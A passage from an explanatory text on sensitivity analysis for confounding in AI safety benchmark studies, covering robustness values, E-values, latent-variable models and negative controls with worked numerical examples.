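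$$f^2 = \frac{r^2}{1-r^2}, \qquad \text{RV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right)$$

In the example with the noisy capability measure, *r* is 0.31, *f*² is 0.107 and the robustness value is 0.28. A hidden confounder can't account for the whole association if it explains less than 28% of the remaining variance in each of the two variables. One that explains more than 28% in one variable could account for it while explaining less than 28% in the other.

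In this example, the hidden confounder is by construction the part of true capability that the noisy measure missed. It explains 35% of the remaining variance in the safety score and 20% of the remaining variance in the criterion, which together are just enough. An unknown variable can therefore be this strong even after an adjustment for capability, which a reader might not have expected.

Treating AgentHarm's adjusted rank correlation of 0.72 as an ordinary partial correlation gives a robustness value of about 0.63. An unmeasured kind of competence would need to be very strong to explain that correlation away. But the lower end of the correlation's interval is 0.17, which gives a robustness value of only 0.16. Cinelli and Hazlett stress that a larger sample makes the estimate, and therefore the robustness value, more precise, but doesn't make the result more robust to confounding. They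 also offer a version of the robustness value that measures how strong a confounder would have to be to make the result statistically insignificant.

Their example, a survey from Darfur, shows what a convincing argument requires. People injured in attacks on their villages had more favourable attitudes to peace, and the robustness value was 13.9%. The attackers knew little about individual villagers but singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was probably the strongest influence on who was harmed. A confounder as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the remaining variance in attitudes and 1% in exposure to violence, so it couldn't remove the effect. This argument depends on knowing how the attacks happened, and outsiders rarely know as much about how developers train their models.

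For outcomes that either happen or don't, a common choice is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. It applies to a risk ratio, the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in another. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) gives the formula for ratios above 1:

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}$$

Suppose models with low safety scores leak private information in 20% of tasks and models with high scores in 10%. The risk ratio is 2, so the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. To explain the whole difference, a hidden trait linked equally strongly to scores and leaks would have to be at least 3.41 times as common among the low-scoring models and make leaks at least 3.41 times as likely. A weaker link on one side requires a stronger one on the other, so if the trait made leaks only 2.5 times as likely, it would have to be at least six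 times as common among the low-scoring models. A trait that made leaks less than twice as likely couldn't explain the whole difference, however common it was.

The E-value is based on a result from Ding and VanderWeele (2015), *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*. The title means that the result doesn't assume a particular form for the confounder. There may be several confounders, they needn't be binary, and their effects may depend on the score. *A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that methods of this type work best for binary outcomes and risk ratios, so they suit rates of refusal or leaking better than an average grade.

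Both methods assume that the adjustments already made were appropriate. If a researcher has adjusted for a collider, the result can be biased even when the robustness value is high. Neither method addresses biased selection of models or items, and neither can establish whether a confounder of the necessary strength exists. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) points out that using such metrics usually requires a direct judgement about how large the bias could plausibly be. A researcher who cannot name the likely confounders has little basis for calling an E-value of 3.41 large or small.

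### Latent-variable models and negative controls

A latent-variable model treats capability as an unobserved quantity and the benchmarks as imperfect measures of it. With several benchmarks, the model can estimate how much of each is error and adjust for the underlying quantity. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend this approach and tested it on data from 604 people who completed two personality questionnaires. Three traits, including extraversion, are supposed to be the same in both. In ordinary regressions, each version of a trait often appeared to predict people's behaviour independently of the other, but this almost never happened in latent-variable models. Honesty-humility, a trait found in only one of the questionnaires, still helped to predict some behaviours, so the method did not remove every association.

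With only one measure of the confounder, the researcher has to assume its reliability. Westfall and Yarkoni advise trying a range of values. In the capability example, the noisy measure gave a partial correlation of 0.31. Correcting for different assumed reliabilities gives quite different answers:

| Assumed reliability | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (no correction) | +0.31 |
| 0.8 | +0.16 |
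| 0.7 (the true value) | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.34 |

A small mistake about reliability can therefore reverse the sign. Using several benchmarks avoids having to guess the reliability, but standard latent-variable models assume that the benchmarks' errors are unrelated once capability is accounted for, and a shared format violates this assumption. These models also need a lot of data. Westfall and Yarkoni found that supporting claims of incremental validity requires surprisingly large samples, and a panel of 20 or 30 evaluated models is unlikely to be enough. Latent-variable models also cannot adjust for a confounder that none of the benchmarks measures.

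A negative control can reveal remaining confounding. The researcher repeats the analysis with an outcome or a cause that should show no effect but that the suspected confounder would still influence. *The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations* examined whether shingles vaccination lowers the risk of dementia, then repeated the analysis with influenza vaccination. People who get vaccinated may be healthier to begin with, which would make both vaccines look protective. The comparison is imperfect because influenza vaccination might itself affect dementia.

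In the capability example, a trivia test could serve as a negative control. Suppose trivia scores correlate 0.75 with true capability and have no other connection with the safety score. After the researcher adjusts for the noisy capability measure, the safety score would still correlate 0.31 with trivia scores, as it did with the criterion. Safety is not a plausible cause of better trivia scores, so the researcher would know from this correlation that the adjustment had failed.

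Noël's probes with randomly swapped labels were a negative control that exposed a problem. Wang and colleagues' customer-service tasks were also a negative control, but showed no detectable association. That result is less informative because the panel may have been too small to detect a real association, or the control may be unrelated to the confounder that matters. For example, a trivia test could reveal that an adjustment for knowledge was inadequate, but it would probably not detect a difference in how well models use tools.
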